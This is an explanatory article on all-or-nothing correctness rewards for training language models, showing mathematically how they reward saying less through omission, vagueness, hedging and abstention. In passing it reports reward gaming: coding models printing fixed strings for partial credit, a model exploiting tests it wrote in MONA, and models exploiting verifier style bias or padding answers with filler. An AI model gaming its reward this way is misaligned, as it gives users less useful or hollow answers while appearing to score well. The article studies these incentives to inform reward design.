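# Conjunctive (all-or-nothing) correctness rewards and the incentive to say less

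## What an all-or-nothing correctness reward is

An all-or-nothing correctness reward is a scoring rule for training language models. An answer earns 1 if every part of it passes a check and 0 if any part fails. The rule is also called a conjunctive reward, after the logical "and" that joins the checks. Developers have used it to train models to write working code and, more recently, to stop stating falsehoods in long answers. The second use also gives the model an incentive to say less, because the model controls how many claims it makes and each additional claim could fail.

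One answer to the question "What did Marie Curie do?" is "Marie Curie was a scientist." Another is "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, discovered polonium and radium with Pierre Curie. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1912 Nobel Prize in Chemistry alone." The second answer scores 0 because she won the chemistry prize in 1911, while the first scores 1. Everything else in the second answer is right, and almost any reader would learn more from it. If it had left out the chemistry prize, it would have scored 1, the same as the first answer.

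### Rewards, claims and verifiers

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program gives each answer a score, called the reward. An update to the model then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training repeats these steps for hundreds of rounds.

Left alone, this process can damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Many designers therefore keep a copy of the model as it was before the training, the reference model, and charge the trained model for moving away from it. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, maximize

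$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities that one model gives to possible answers differ from those of another; it is zero when the two models are identical. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Some designs do without it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, removed the penalty from their version of the algorithm.

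In a factual answer, the parts that need checking are claims. A claim is one statement that can be true or false on its own, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". A verifier, usually a second language model, compares the claims with evidence such as web pages. If the verifier finds that the evidence backs a claim, the claim is called supported and is treated as correct. This method is imperfect because verifiers make mistakes and the evidence may not cover a claim that is true.

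Let v_i be 1 if claim i passes and 0 if it fails. For an answer with n claims the reward is

$$R(y)=v_1\times v_2\times\dots\times v_n$$

and a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the answer contains no claims, there is no factor that could be zero, and by the usual convention an empty product equals 1. Working designs follow the convention. Wang and colleagues count a refusal with zero claims as a correct response when they measure accuracy, and the reward of Chen and colleagues is 1 when the model says "I don't know". Declining to answer in this way is called abstention.

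The reward R depends only on whether an answer's factual precision is perfect, not on its coverage. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims made. Coverage, or recall, is the share of what a good answer should contain that the given answer includes. If the long answer about Curie is split into six claims, five are supported, so its precision is five sixths. If a good answer should name the two elements and the two prizes, the long answer's coverage is three quarters. The short answer has perfect precision and no coverage.

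This gap between truth and usefulness was known well before anyone trained models on such a reward. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and it counts an answer as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. The paper notes that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this definition. It therefore scores informativeness separately, based on whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question, and compares the two scores to precision and recall. The best model, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21%. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, one small model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects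 light, a filler claim that is true but doesn't help answer the question. Researchers still report both scores. *Listen to the Layers* (2026), for example, reports them along with their product.

### Lists that the task fixes and lists that the writer chooses

Whether an all-or-nothing reward shrinks answers depends on what determines the list of parts that must be correct. In programming, the task normally does. Together AI, a company that trains and hosts open models, gave its coding agent DeepSWE a reward of 1 for a patch that passed a selected set of tests within five minutes, and 0 for a patch that failed any test or ran out of time. Some of those tests passed before the patch and had to keep passing, while others failed before and had to pass afterward. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* describes the same rule for another coding model.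 The model cannot shorten the list of tests. A blank patch earns 0 because the failing tests still fail, and a patch that repairs nine faults out of ten also earns 0.

Suppose the parts pass independently, part j with probability p_j. If the list of m parts is fixed, the expected reward is p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m, and the model can raise it only by getting better at the parts. If the model chooses the list, it can also change the number of parts. Adding a claim that passes with probability p multiplies the expected reward by p, so an extra claim can't raise the expected reward, but cutting a doubtful one does. Both kinds of part can appear in a single document. On a medical form where the dosage is required and remarks are optional, a blank dosage field fails the check, while a blank remarks field passes.

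When the list of requirements is fixed, demanding all of them can correct a fault of partial credit, which lets easy items make up for failing the one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments with medical checklists, where the usual reward adds up points for each item satisfied. A reminder to drink water may then add as many points as the right decision about an emergency. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with this kind of reward raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the per-question checklists of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and the training had not used. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

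The remedy was to sort the items into a few groups and reward a group only if the answer satisfied every item in it. Within a group, the expected gain from satisfying one item is then proportional to the chance that all the others are satisfied, so the last missing item adds the group's full reward, while an easy item on its own adds almost nothing. Grouping the items without rewording them recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method reached 36.8 there and 35.0 on the checklists. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and an AI judge did the scoring, with no clinicians involved. The shortfall arises partly because a list of things to include does not forbid burying them in other text. The full method therefore also gives each group a condition that cancels its reward, for example if the answer delays urgent care.

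*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea more selectively. The reward is a weighted sum over the checklist, but a multiplier sets it to zero if the answer fails any item marked essential or only partly satisfies two of them. The remaining items affect the score only when the answer passes this test.

A model can still game a reward for code if it writes the tests. In one experiment in *MONA* (2025), a model wrote tests and then code, and the reward for the code was mainly the fraction of those tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit this setup across the two steps. Because the reward was a fraction, the experiment isn't evidence about all-or-nothing scoring in particular, but it does show that who controls the list of checks matters more than the domain.

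### Forms of the reward

For factual answers, the reward has a lenient and a strict form. In the lenient form, Chen and colleagues collect web pages for each prompt in advance, retrieve the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and give the passages and the whole answer to a verifier. The verifier returns 0 if it finds a clear contradiction and 1 otherwise, so a claim passes if the passages don't address it. Its instructions include the sentence "Omitting information is not a factual error."

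In the strict form, which Wang and colleagues use, the factual part of the reward is 1 only if the judge finds that the reference text supports every claim. The instructions tell the judge to mark a sentence as unsupported unless it can find a clear excerpt, so a true statement fails if the reference doesn't contain it. Greetings, opinions and disclaimers pass without support. The strict form should push harder toward omission than the other form, because even correct detail is risky when the reference covers little. Wang and colleagues recognized some of this risk and subtract up to 0.2 for an answer with little information.

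A year later, much the same team isolated the strict rule in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They define G(y) as 1 if the judge marks no sentence as unsupported or contradictory and 0 otherwise. They note the rule's weakness, which is that it penalizes unsupported content but not missing content. In their training runs, an answer too short to judge meaningfully receives a fixed penalty. This deters empty answers, but a model can still earn the reward with a short, safe one.

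An older form comes from mathematical reasoning, where the parts are the steps of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to estimate the probability that each step is correct. They scored each solution by the probability that every step is correct, calculated as the product of the step probabilities. They also tested using the lowest step probability as the score. When steps of ambiguous quality counted as correct, 78.2% of test problems were solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. When those steps counted as wrong, the minimum was slightly ahead, 77.8% to 77.4%. They noted that the product creates "a slight bias against solutions with a larger number of steps".

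The bias comes from multiplying the probabilities. Five steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a product of 0.90, and twenty give 0.67, although no single step is any worse. The minimum is 0.98 in both cases. (If each step is marked 0 or 1, the product and the minimum are always equal.) The bias did little harm in 2023, but this is weak evidence about training, because Lightman and colleagues used the score to pick the best of up to 1,860 finished solutions to each problem, not to train the model that wrote them. Picking among finished solutions cannot make them shorter, but reinforcement learning could, because it changes what the model writes. A mathematical solution also has to reach the right final answer, which limits how much the model can leave out.

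The later paper *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) kept the product of step probabilities as the score of a solution. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the pass/fail version, in which one wrong step invalidates the whole path, as a reward for reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing among solutions, instead averages over the steps, with partial credit for neutral ones. It then keeps the score below 0.3 if the final answer is judged wrong and raises it to at least 0.5 if the answer is judged right. An average does not fall merely because a solution has more steps, so this design removes the length bias.

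### Why designers choose it

Chen and colleagues chose a binary reward partly because it leaves no partial credit to exploit. A graded score can rise through changes in style that don't make an answer more accurate. When they used the same verifier to give a rating from 0 to 10, the model in training learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

*Agnostics* (2025) trains models to program in less common languages. Its normal reward is 1 for a program that passes all its tests. In a side experiment, a program that ran to the end but gave wrong output received 0.2. The model trained with the normal reward solved 24.76% of held-out problems, compared with 13.33% and 15.62% in two runs with partial credit. Some of the programs just printed a fixed string such as "0", regardless of the problem.

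Two further reasons are that binary rewards had already worked well in mathematics and programming, and that having a verifier read the whole answer once takes less compute than extracting every claim and checking each separately. Chen and colleagues measured two to four times the throughput. But the saving comes from the single reading, which doesn't require an all-or-nothing score. Chen and colleagues' 0-to-10 rating also needed only one reading, while Wang and colleagues split answers into claims and still gave a binary mark.

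The successes in code are also a weaker precedent for factual answers because the task fixed the list of things to check. In code, an all-or-nothing reward removes the 0.2 that partial credit would give a program that prints "0". In a factual answer, the nearest equivalent is "I don't know" or one safe sentence, which gets the full reward of 1. Chen and colleagues want some such answers, since a model that lacks the knowledge should say so. They rely on the KL penalty to keep the model from answering this way everywhere, and they report that with a suitable β their models kept most of their correct detail.

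## Working out how many claims the reward asks for

How strong the KL penalty needs to be depends on how strongly the reward itself favors short answers. We can calculate the strength of that incentive using probability theory, without considering a training algorithm. The calculation assumes a writer who knows the chance that each possible claim will pass and always picks the answer with the highest expected reward. A real model may never reach that optimum, but the reward pushes it in that direction.

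### The product of the probabilities

When claims pass or fail independently, the expected reward is the product of their probabilities of passing, so adding a claim that isn't certain to pass lowers it. An answer with no claims therefore maximizes the expected reward. If the designer rules out empty answers, the best strategy is to make as few claims as the rules allow and choose the ones most likely to pass, whether or not they are useful.

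*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shortcut. A language model can produce one correct fact far more easily than a detailed answer with 50 correct facts, yet both have perfect factual precision. The table gives the chance that an answer passes when all its claims are equally reliable.

| Chance that each claim passes | 1 claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
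|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0.349 | 0.122 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.774 | 0.599 | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.605 |

An answer with 50 claims needs each claim to be 98.6% certain to pass half the time. Some models are about that good in favorable conditions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five domains, including law and finance, when the model can browse the web. Better models weaken the incentive to say less but don't remove it. When each claim carries a 1% risk of error (the bottom row), dropping one claim gains almost nothing, but cutting an answer from 50 claims to one raises its chance of passing from 0.605 to 0.99.

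A system can score very well on this measure while giving almost no answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies a filter that deletes doubtful claims from finished answers, aiming for a chosen share of answers to contain only supported claims. With a 95% target, GPT-4o-mini's answers met this condition 97.20% of the time on the HotpotQA question set and 96.43% of the time on NQ. But empty answers counted as meeting it, and only 10.80% of answers on HotpotQA and 9.70% on NQ had any claims left. Of those, only 78.48% and 71.72% were fully supported. Nobody trained a model to do this, so the result isn't evidence about what training does.

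For a less extreme case, take a short biography of a little-known chemist. The model could make six claims:

- She was a chemist (0.99).
- She was born in France (0.97).
- She taught in Lyon (0.95).
- She was born in 1902 (0.85).
- She won her main prize in 1948 (0.70).
- A particular person supervised her doctorate (0.50).

The number after each claim is its chance of passing. If the model adds the claims in this order and they are independent, the biography's chance of passing is 0.99 with one claim, then 0.960, 0.912, 0.775, 0.543 and 0.271 with all six. A reader might accept some risk of error to get the date of birth, but under the all-or-nothing reward, adding even the second claim lowers the chance of passing by about three percentage points.

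### When errors come together

Independence is a strong assumption. If the model has confused the chemist with someone of the same name, most of the claims will be wrong together. If it has the right person, most of them may be right together. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the chance P(pass) that the whole answer passes still has limits. With p_i for the probability that claim i passes, they are:

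$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{pass})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

The lower limit applies when no two errors occur in the same answer, so the probability of at least one error is the sum of their probabilities. If that sum is 1 or more, the limit is zero. The upper limit applies when the errors overlap as much as possible, so that the riskiest claim is wrong whenever a safer one is. Ten claims that are each correct with probability 0.9 could all be correct anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, compared with 35% if their errors are independent.

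These limits don't change the direction of the incentive. An additional claim never raises the chance of passing, however the errors are related, because two claims can't both pass more often than one of them does. Dependence only changes how much the chance falls. Each new claim multiplies the chance by the probability that it passes given that all the others do, which can be much higher than the probability that it passes on its own. The conditional probability is 1 for any claim that follows from what the answer already states. After "born in Lyon", for example, the model can add "born in France" without lowering its chance of passing, though this tells most readers almost nothing new.

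Comparing error rates per claim with error rates per response indicates how far errors cluster in practice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* says only that the per-claim rates are far lower, because most responses contain many claims. For four earlier models, OpenAI published both rates, measured on ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled. In the answers of gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and the average answer had 7.2 correct claims. If errors were independent and all answers had this average length, about 29% of answers would contain an error. The published figure is 4.8%. For o3, an older model, the same calculation gives about 70%, and the published figure is 22.0%.

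The comparison is weaker evidence of clustering than it looks, because the published figures for whole answers count only major errors. Some of the gap must come from answers whose only errors were minor, and the figures don't show how much. A designer who needs to know how much an extra claim lowers the chance of passing has to measure how often whole answers pass at different lengths, because neither the product nor the error rate per claim shows this.

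### Paying for the number of claims

One obvious repair is to make a long correct answer worth more than a short one. Let an answer with n claims earn n if every claim passes, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward becomes

$$n\times P(\text{pass})$$

and an empty answer earns nothing. Suppose the answer already has n claims. Another independent claim with probability p raises the possible payment from n to n + 1 but multiplies the chance of collecting it by p. The claim is worth adding only if p(n + 1) is greater than n, which means

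$$p>\frac{n}{n+1}$$

For the chemist's biography, the figures are as follows.

| Claims made | Last claim added | Its chance of passing | Bar it must clear | Chance that the answer passes | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chemist | 0.99 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 2 | born in France | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.960 | 1.92 |
| 3 | taught in Lyon | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.912 | 2.74 |
| 4 | born in 1902 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 3.10 |
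| 5 | prize in 1948 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.543 | 2.71 |
| 6 | doctoral supervisor | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.271 | 1.63 |

The biography with the highest average reward has four claims. The fifth claim, the year of the prize, falls below the threshold of 0.80. No later claim can qualify either, because the threshold keeps rising while the remaining claims get less certain. If errors clustered in the same biographies as much as possible, five claims would be best. They would pass 70% of the time and earn 3.5 on average, compared with 3.4 for four claims and 3.0 for six.

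The required probability rises with length because one wrong claim loses the reward for all the others, and a longer answer has more reward to lose. After nine claims, the next one needs a probability above 0.90, and after 49 it needs more than 0.98. A writer following this rule would include a detail that is 85% certain in a short biography but omit it from a long one, which is odd because the reader is equally interested in it in both. Scoring claims one by one, with a fixed penalty for each error, keeps the required probability the same at any length.

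When all claims have the same probability, calculus gives the best length. Setting the derivative of n × pⁿ to zero gives

$$n^{*}=-\frac{1}{\ln p}$$

At p = 0.9 this is about 9.5, and answers with nine and ten claims tie for the highest expected reward. At 0.95 the best length is 19 or 20 claims, and at 0.99 it is 99 or 100. So a reward that grows with the number of claims produces long answers, provided the model has enough claims to make.

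The same formula implies that an answer of the best length passes with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%, whatever the value of p. When claims become more reliable, the writer makes more of them, and about 63% of answers still contain an error. This is a poor result for a designer who introduced the all-or-nothing rule to get error-free answers. Four claims about the chemist pass 77.5% of the time only because any further claims about her would be less safe than the first few.

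If the reward grows more slowly than the number of claims, the best answer is shorter and more likely to pass. When a passing answer earns n^k, with k between 0 and 1, the best length for equal claims is −k/ln p, and the pass rate there is about e^(−k). A reward of the square root of n, for example, gives a pass rate of 61% and a best length about half that for a reward of n. The chemist's best answer then has three claims. No choice of k gives both long answers and a high pass rate when the claims are uncertain, because each added claim lowers the pass rate.

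A reward that grows with the number of claims also depends on what counts as one claim. The judge that Wang and colleagues use, for example, splits the response into sentences and labels each one. If the reward grew with the number of sentences this judge found, a model could raise its reward by splitting the same facts into shorter sentences. The plain all-or-nothing reward doesn't have this problem, because three facts must all be right whether they are in one sentence or three.

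Filler is an easier way to raise the count. A claim that is certain to pass clears any bar, so the writer gains by adding as many as the question permits. Filler can also push out real content. If the chemist's biography opened with three certain but useless claims, her year of birth would be the seventh claim instead of the fourth. The bar would then be 6/7, or 0.857, and the claim, at 0.85, would no longer clear it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Every statement in it could be true and the detail ample, but the model would be useless.

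### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far, a claim's chance of passing has equaled its chance of being true. Real verifiers also reject some true claims, and under an all-or-nothing rule one such error fails the whole answer. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer with 30 true claims passes with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, while an answer with five passes about 90% of the time. A model that knew everything would therefore still gain by saying less. Even if the reward for a passing answer were proportional to its number of claims, that model would maximize its expected reward with 49 or 50 claims.

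False alarms on this scale are plausible. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues argue that no method can verify the accuracy of long answers consistently and precisely, and that even the best language models struggle to judge them because the models also hallucinate. OpenAI likewise warns that the models it uses to detect errors may make mistakes.

Verifiers miss errors too. Let f be the share of true claims that the verifier rejects and m the share of false claims that it accepts. A claim that is true with probability p then passes with probability

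$$q=p(1-f)+(1-p)m$$

and q takes the place of p in all the earlier calculations. The two kinds of mistake push in different directions. With f at 2% and m at 50%, the year of the chemist's prize is true with probability 0.70 but passes with probability 0.836. If the reward pays for the number of claims, that is enough to clear the bar of 0.80, and the biography grows by a claim that is wrong three times in ten. Under the plain reward, missed errors only make doubtful claims cheaper. Each claim still lowers the expected reward unless it is sure to pass.

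The rates also differ from claim to claim, which matters most in the strict form of the reward, where the evidence has to contain the claim. Suppose the model knows an obscure detail for certain, but the reference text leaves out such details one time in five. The claim passes with probability 0.8, less often than a well-documented date that the model gets right 85% of the time. The reward then favors what is easy to look up over what the model knows best, and it would do so even if the model made no errors.

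### Vaguer claims, hedges and silence

Besides leaving a claim out, the model can say less by making it vaguer. "Born in 1902" passes with probability 0.85, while "born around the start of the century" might pass with probability 0.98. The second statement is true whenever the first is, and it can also be true when the first is false.

Karl Popper (1959) made this point in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* by comparing the law that all planets move in circles with the law that they move in ellipses. Every circle is an ellipse, so any observation that refutes the ellipse law also refutes the circle law, but not the other way round. The circle law rules out more, so it has more content and is less probable. When one theory implies another in this way, no evidence can make it the more probable one. Learning more raises the chance that a language model's precise claim is true, but not above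 the chance that a vaguer claim it implies is true.

Popper's probability is a logical relation between statements, not the rate at which a verifier passes them. A careless verifier could accept a precise claim and reject a vaguer one that follows from it, but a consistent verifier passes the vaguer claim at least as often. Popper remarked in a footnote that anyone who prizes high probability should make as few statements as possible, and ideally stay silent. He wanted scientists to prefer bold theories that could fail a test. In his view, cautious predictions such as those of palmists and soothsayers earn no credit for coming true, but an all-or-nothing reward gives them full credit.

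Rewarding the number of claims makes vagueness more attractive, because a vague claim counts as much as a precise one. Suppose the model replaces the last three claims about the chemist with "born around the start of the century" (0.98), "won a prize in mid-career" (0.95) and "studied under an established chemist" (0.90). All six claims then pass together 76% of the time, and the average reward is 4.59, compared with 3.10 for the best set of precise claims. The answer now contains six claims instead of four, but it no longer gives the year of birth.

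A writer who is unsure of the year does better to give the decade than to invent a date. Two research methods make uncertain claims less specific in this way. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites them instead of deleting them or attaching a confidence level, and finds a clear trade-off between factuality and specificity on two sets of questions. It also trains a model to make the adjustment itself. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses a threshold on the model's confidence to control how much detail to keep, and a higher threshold gives more reliable but less detailed text. Both methods weigh the lost detail against the gain in reliability. An all-or-nothing reward doesn't penalize lost detail, so even a writer who is 99% sure of the year gains by giving the decade.

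People who ask for estimates penalize vagueness. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had participants rank estimates of uncertain quantities in three studies, and found that the sum of an accuracy term and an informativeness term fitted the rankings. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. After learning that the answer was 159, participants compared the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that 90% preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the answer. An all-or-nothing check would give the narrow range 0 and the wide one 1.

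The 1997 paper also shows that people are reluctant to give vague estimates, even on request. Asked for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, 43 participants gave ranges that contained it only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. Yaniv and Foster suggest that the timing of rewards may contribute, because listeners notice at once whether an estimate is informative but often learn much later whether it was accurate. By contrast, training on an all-or-nothing reward checks accuracy right after every answer and never rewards informativeness.

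Hedges work similarly, but they weaken the assertion and keep its content. Evidence that the chemist was born in 1904 contradicts "she was born in 1902", but it doesn't clearly contradict "she may have been born in 1902". The lenient verifier of Chen, Asai and colleagues fails an answer only for a clear contradiction, so it could pass the hedged sentence. Whether a hedge improves the chance of reward therefore depends on the verifier's instructions. If it does, training encourages the model to hedge even its high-confidence claims.

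The last option is to decline to answer. In the experiments reported in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008), participants chose how precise to be, and those who knew little could not be both confident and informative. They often answered more precisely than their confidence justified, but they could avoid this conflict by answering "don't know" when that was allowed.

Whether a model should abstain depends on the score the designer gives abstention. Suppose abstention scores a, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. On a question with a single answer, the model should respond only if its chance of being right exceeds a. With a at 0, any guess is at least as good as abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that this kind of scoring rewards guessing, since most scoreboards rank models by accuracy alone and a model that guesses looks better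 than one that admits uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time and o4-mini only 1%. With a at 1, as in the reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, the model should answer only if it is certain.

Rewarding the number of claims brings the reward for abstaining back to 0, because an answer without claims earns nothing. Any first claim with some chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so a model that knows nothing about the chemist should still guess. A designer can prevent this by also giving abstention a reward of 1. The four-claim biography, with an expected reward of 3.10, is still better than abstaining. But if the model's two best claims about someone had probabilities of only 0.6 and 0.5, its expected reward for answering would be at most 0.6, and it would do better to say that it doesn't know.

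## What training does with the reward

Under a plain all-or-nothing reward, a writer who knows how likely each claim is to be correct would immediately choose to say nothing. A language model in training reaches that behavior slowly, or not at all. It starts out behaving like its reference model and changes a little at each update, and training can only reinforce kinds of answer that it already sometimes gives. Many designs also penalize it for diverging from the reference model. Depending on these constraints, and on how well the model can learn which of its claims are wrong, it may drop a tenth of its claims or stop answering altogether.

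### The best model under a KL penalty

Start with an ideal case in which training can produce any distribution over answers at all. For one prompt, let P₀ be the reference model's pass rate and z the pass rate after training. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL penalty into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(z\|P_0)+z\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\|\pi^{+}_{\mathrm{ref}})+(1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{-}\|\pi^{-}_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

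The first part is the cost of changing the pass rate. The second is the cost of changing the proportions among passing answers (marked +), and the third does the same for failing answers (marked −). The reward depends only on z, so rearranging the passing answers among themselves costs something and earns nothing. The best model therefore leaves those proportions alone, and likewise for the failing answers. That leaves only z to choose. Setting the derivative of z − β KL(z‖P₀) to zero gives

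$$\frac{z}{1-z}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}$$

so the best model has the reference model's odds of passing multiplied by exp(1/β). For a single answer y, the same result reads

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Relative to the failing answers, every passing answer goes up by the same factor, whether it is three words long or three pages.

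As β falls, the factor grows and the probability of a failing answer approaches zero. The limit is the filtered model, which gives each passing answer the probability π_ref(y)/P₀ and each failing answer zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that of all the models that always pass, this one is closest to the reference model. Without the penalty, all models that always pass are equally good, with an expected reward of 1, whether they keep the full variety of correct answers or reply "I don't know" to everything.

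Some developers deliberately drop the penalty, as Wang and colleagues did. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty keeps a model in the region where a learned reward is accurate, so it is unnecessary with a rule-based verifier. That argument addresses rewards that score some answers wrongly. But an all-or-nothing reward can score every answer correctly and still give all passing answers the same score, in which case the penalty can affect which of them the model gives.

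The formula also shows that β is hard to set, because its effect depends on how often the reference model already passes. With β at 0.23, a reference model that passes 10% of the time ends at about 90%, while one that starts at 50% ends near 99%. Dymetman suggests choosing the final pass rate first, estimating P₀ from a batch of the reference model's answers, and solving for β.

In practice designers use much smaller values of β. Chen and colleagues, who train with the lenient form of the reward, got overly short answers at β = 0.001 but not at 0.003. This difference must come from how real training departs from the ideal, because the ideal optimum is practically the same at both values. The factor is exp(1000) at β = 0.001 and exp(333) at β = 0.003, and either is large enough to make the best model practically identical to the filtered model.

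### When the filtered model is out of reach

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its architecture and training limit which distributions it can produce. It can easily learn to repeat a single passing answer, but learning to spread probability over all passing answers in the same proportions as the reference model is much harder, because the choices at every point in the text have to fit together.

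Dymetman argues that a small β then favors collapse onto a few answers. The comparison between two candidate models depends on the difference in their pass rates minus β times the difference in their distances from the reference model. When β is small, even a slight lead in pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety. The filtered model would win, but it isn't among the candidates. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

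Its toy experiment is small enough to compute exactly. Each answer is a string of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible strings pass, and the reference model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The model in training chooses its third symbol based only on the second. Because it can't directly check whether the third matches the first, its only reliable way to pass is to use the same symbol throughout.

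| 1/β | What the trained model writes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over about 19 strings |
| 5 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 10 | 000 in 97% |
| 100 | 000 in 99.6% |

The filtered model would give about 49% of its probability to the six passing strings that the trained model stops producing. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the trained model is 0.67 away from the filtered model, although a model with the same limitation can get within 0.37. Dymetman takes this as evidence that the objective is at fault. But the alternatives that stay closer to the filtered model pass far less often, and one passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. The trained model passes almost always, so a designer who insists on error-free output might well prefer 000.

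Removing the limitation doesn't fully prevent collapse. A model that used both earlier symbols could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when trained from the reference model with a small β. The steep early gain in pass rate pushed it toward a single string. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, make the filtered model the explicit target of training. They attribute the loss of variety to the direction in which the usual objective measures distance. That direction penalizes a model heavily for giving answers that the target excludes, but only mildly for neglecting answers that the target includes. The opposite direction penalizes neglect but leaves some probability on wrong answers. One parameter in their method adjusts between the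 two directions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Settings near the usual direction gave the best chance of proving a theorem on a single attempt, and settings near the opposite direction gave the best chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the KL penalty as a weak safeguard. According to the paper, maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty does not remove that pressure and counteracts it only when carefully tuned.

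Someone searching for a proof can use 256 attempts, but someone asking about a chemist usually reads one answer, so in factual writing lost variety matters mainly because of which answers remain. The filtered model is also harder to reach here than in the toy experiment. The verifier passes "born in 1902" and fails "born in 1904", so a model that never fails has to have learned the year. Training may teach it the year for the prompts it practices on. On a new prompt about someone whose birth year it never learned, it can only guess, give a less specific date or leave the year out.

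### How the mix of lengths shifts

Chen and colleagues state that their method preserves "the distribution of error-free responses", and in the ideal case it does. If the reference model gives one error-free answer twice as often as another, so does the filtered model. But the average answer still gets shorter, because long answers fail more often than short ones and so are removed more often.

Suppose each claim that the reference model writes passes with probability p, independently of the others. An answer with n claims survives the filter with probability pⁿ, so the filtered model's share of answers with n claims is proportional to

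$$P_{\mathrm{ref}}(n)\times p^{n}$$

How far the average falls depends on how the reference model's lengths are spread. The table works out three cases with p = 0.9.

| Reference model's habit | Average claims before | Average claims after | Answers with no claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths cluster around 30 (Poisson distribution) | 30 | 27 | almost none in both |
| Before each claim, a 3% chance of stopping (geometric distribution) | 32 | 7 | 3% and 13% |
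| Abstains 2% of the time, otherwise makes 30 claims | 29 | 20 | 2% and 32% |

In the Poisson case, the filter has few short answers to select, because the reference model almost never writes fewer than 15 claims. Multiplying a Poisson distribution by pⁿ gives another Poisson distribution whose mean is p times the old one, here 27. In the geometric case, the reference model often stops early, and these short answers are the most likely to pass the filter. The chance of writing another claim drops from 0.97 to 0.97 × 0.9, or 0.873.

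In the third case, suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are abstentions. The other 980 make 30 claims each, and only about 42 of those answers contain no errors. The filter removes the remaining 938, leaving 62. The ratio of abstentions to error-free long answers is still 20 to 42, so the method has preserved the distribution of error-free answers, but the model now abstains about a third of the time instead of once in fifty.

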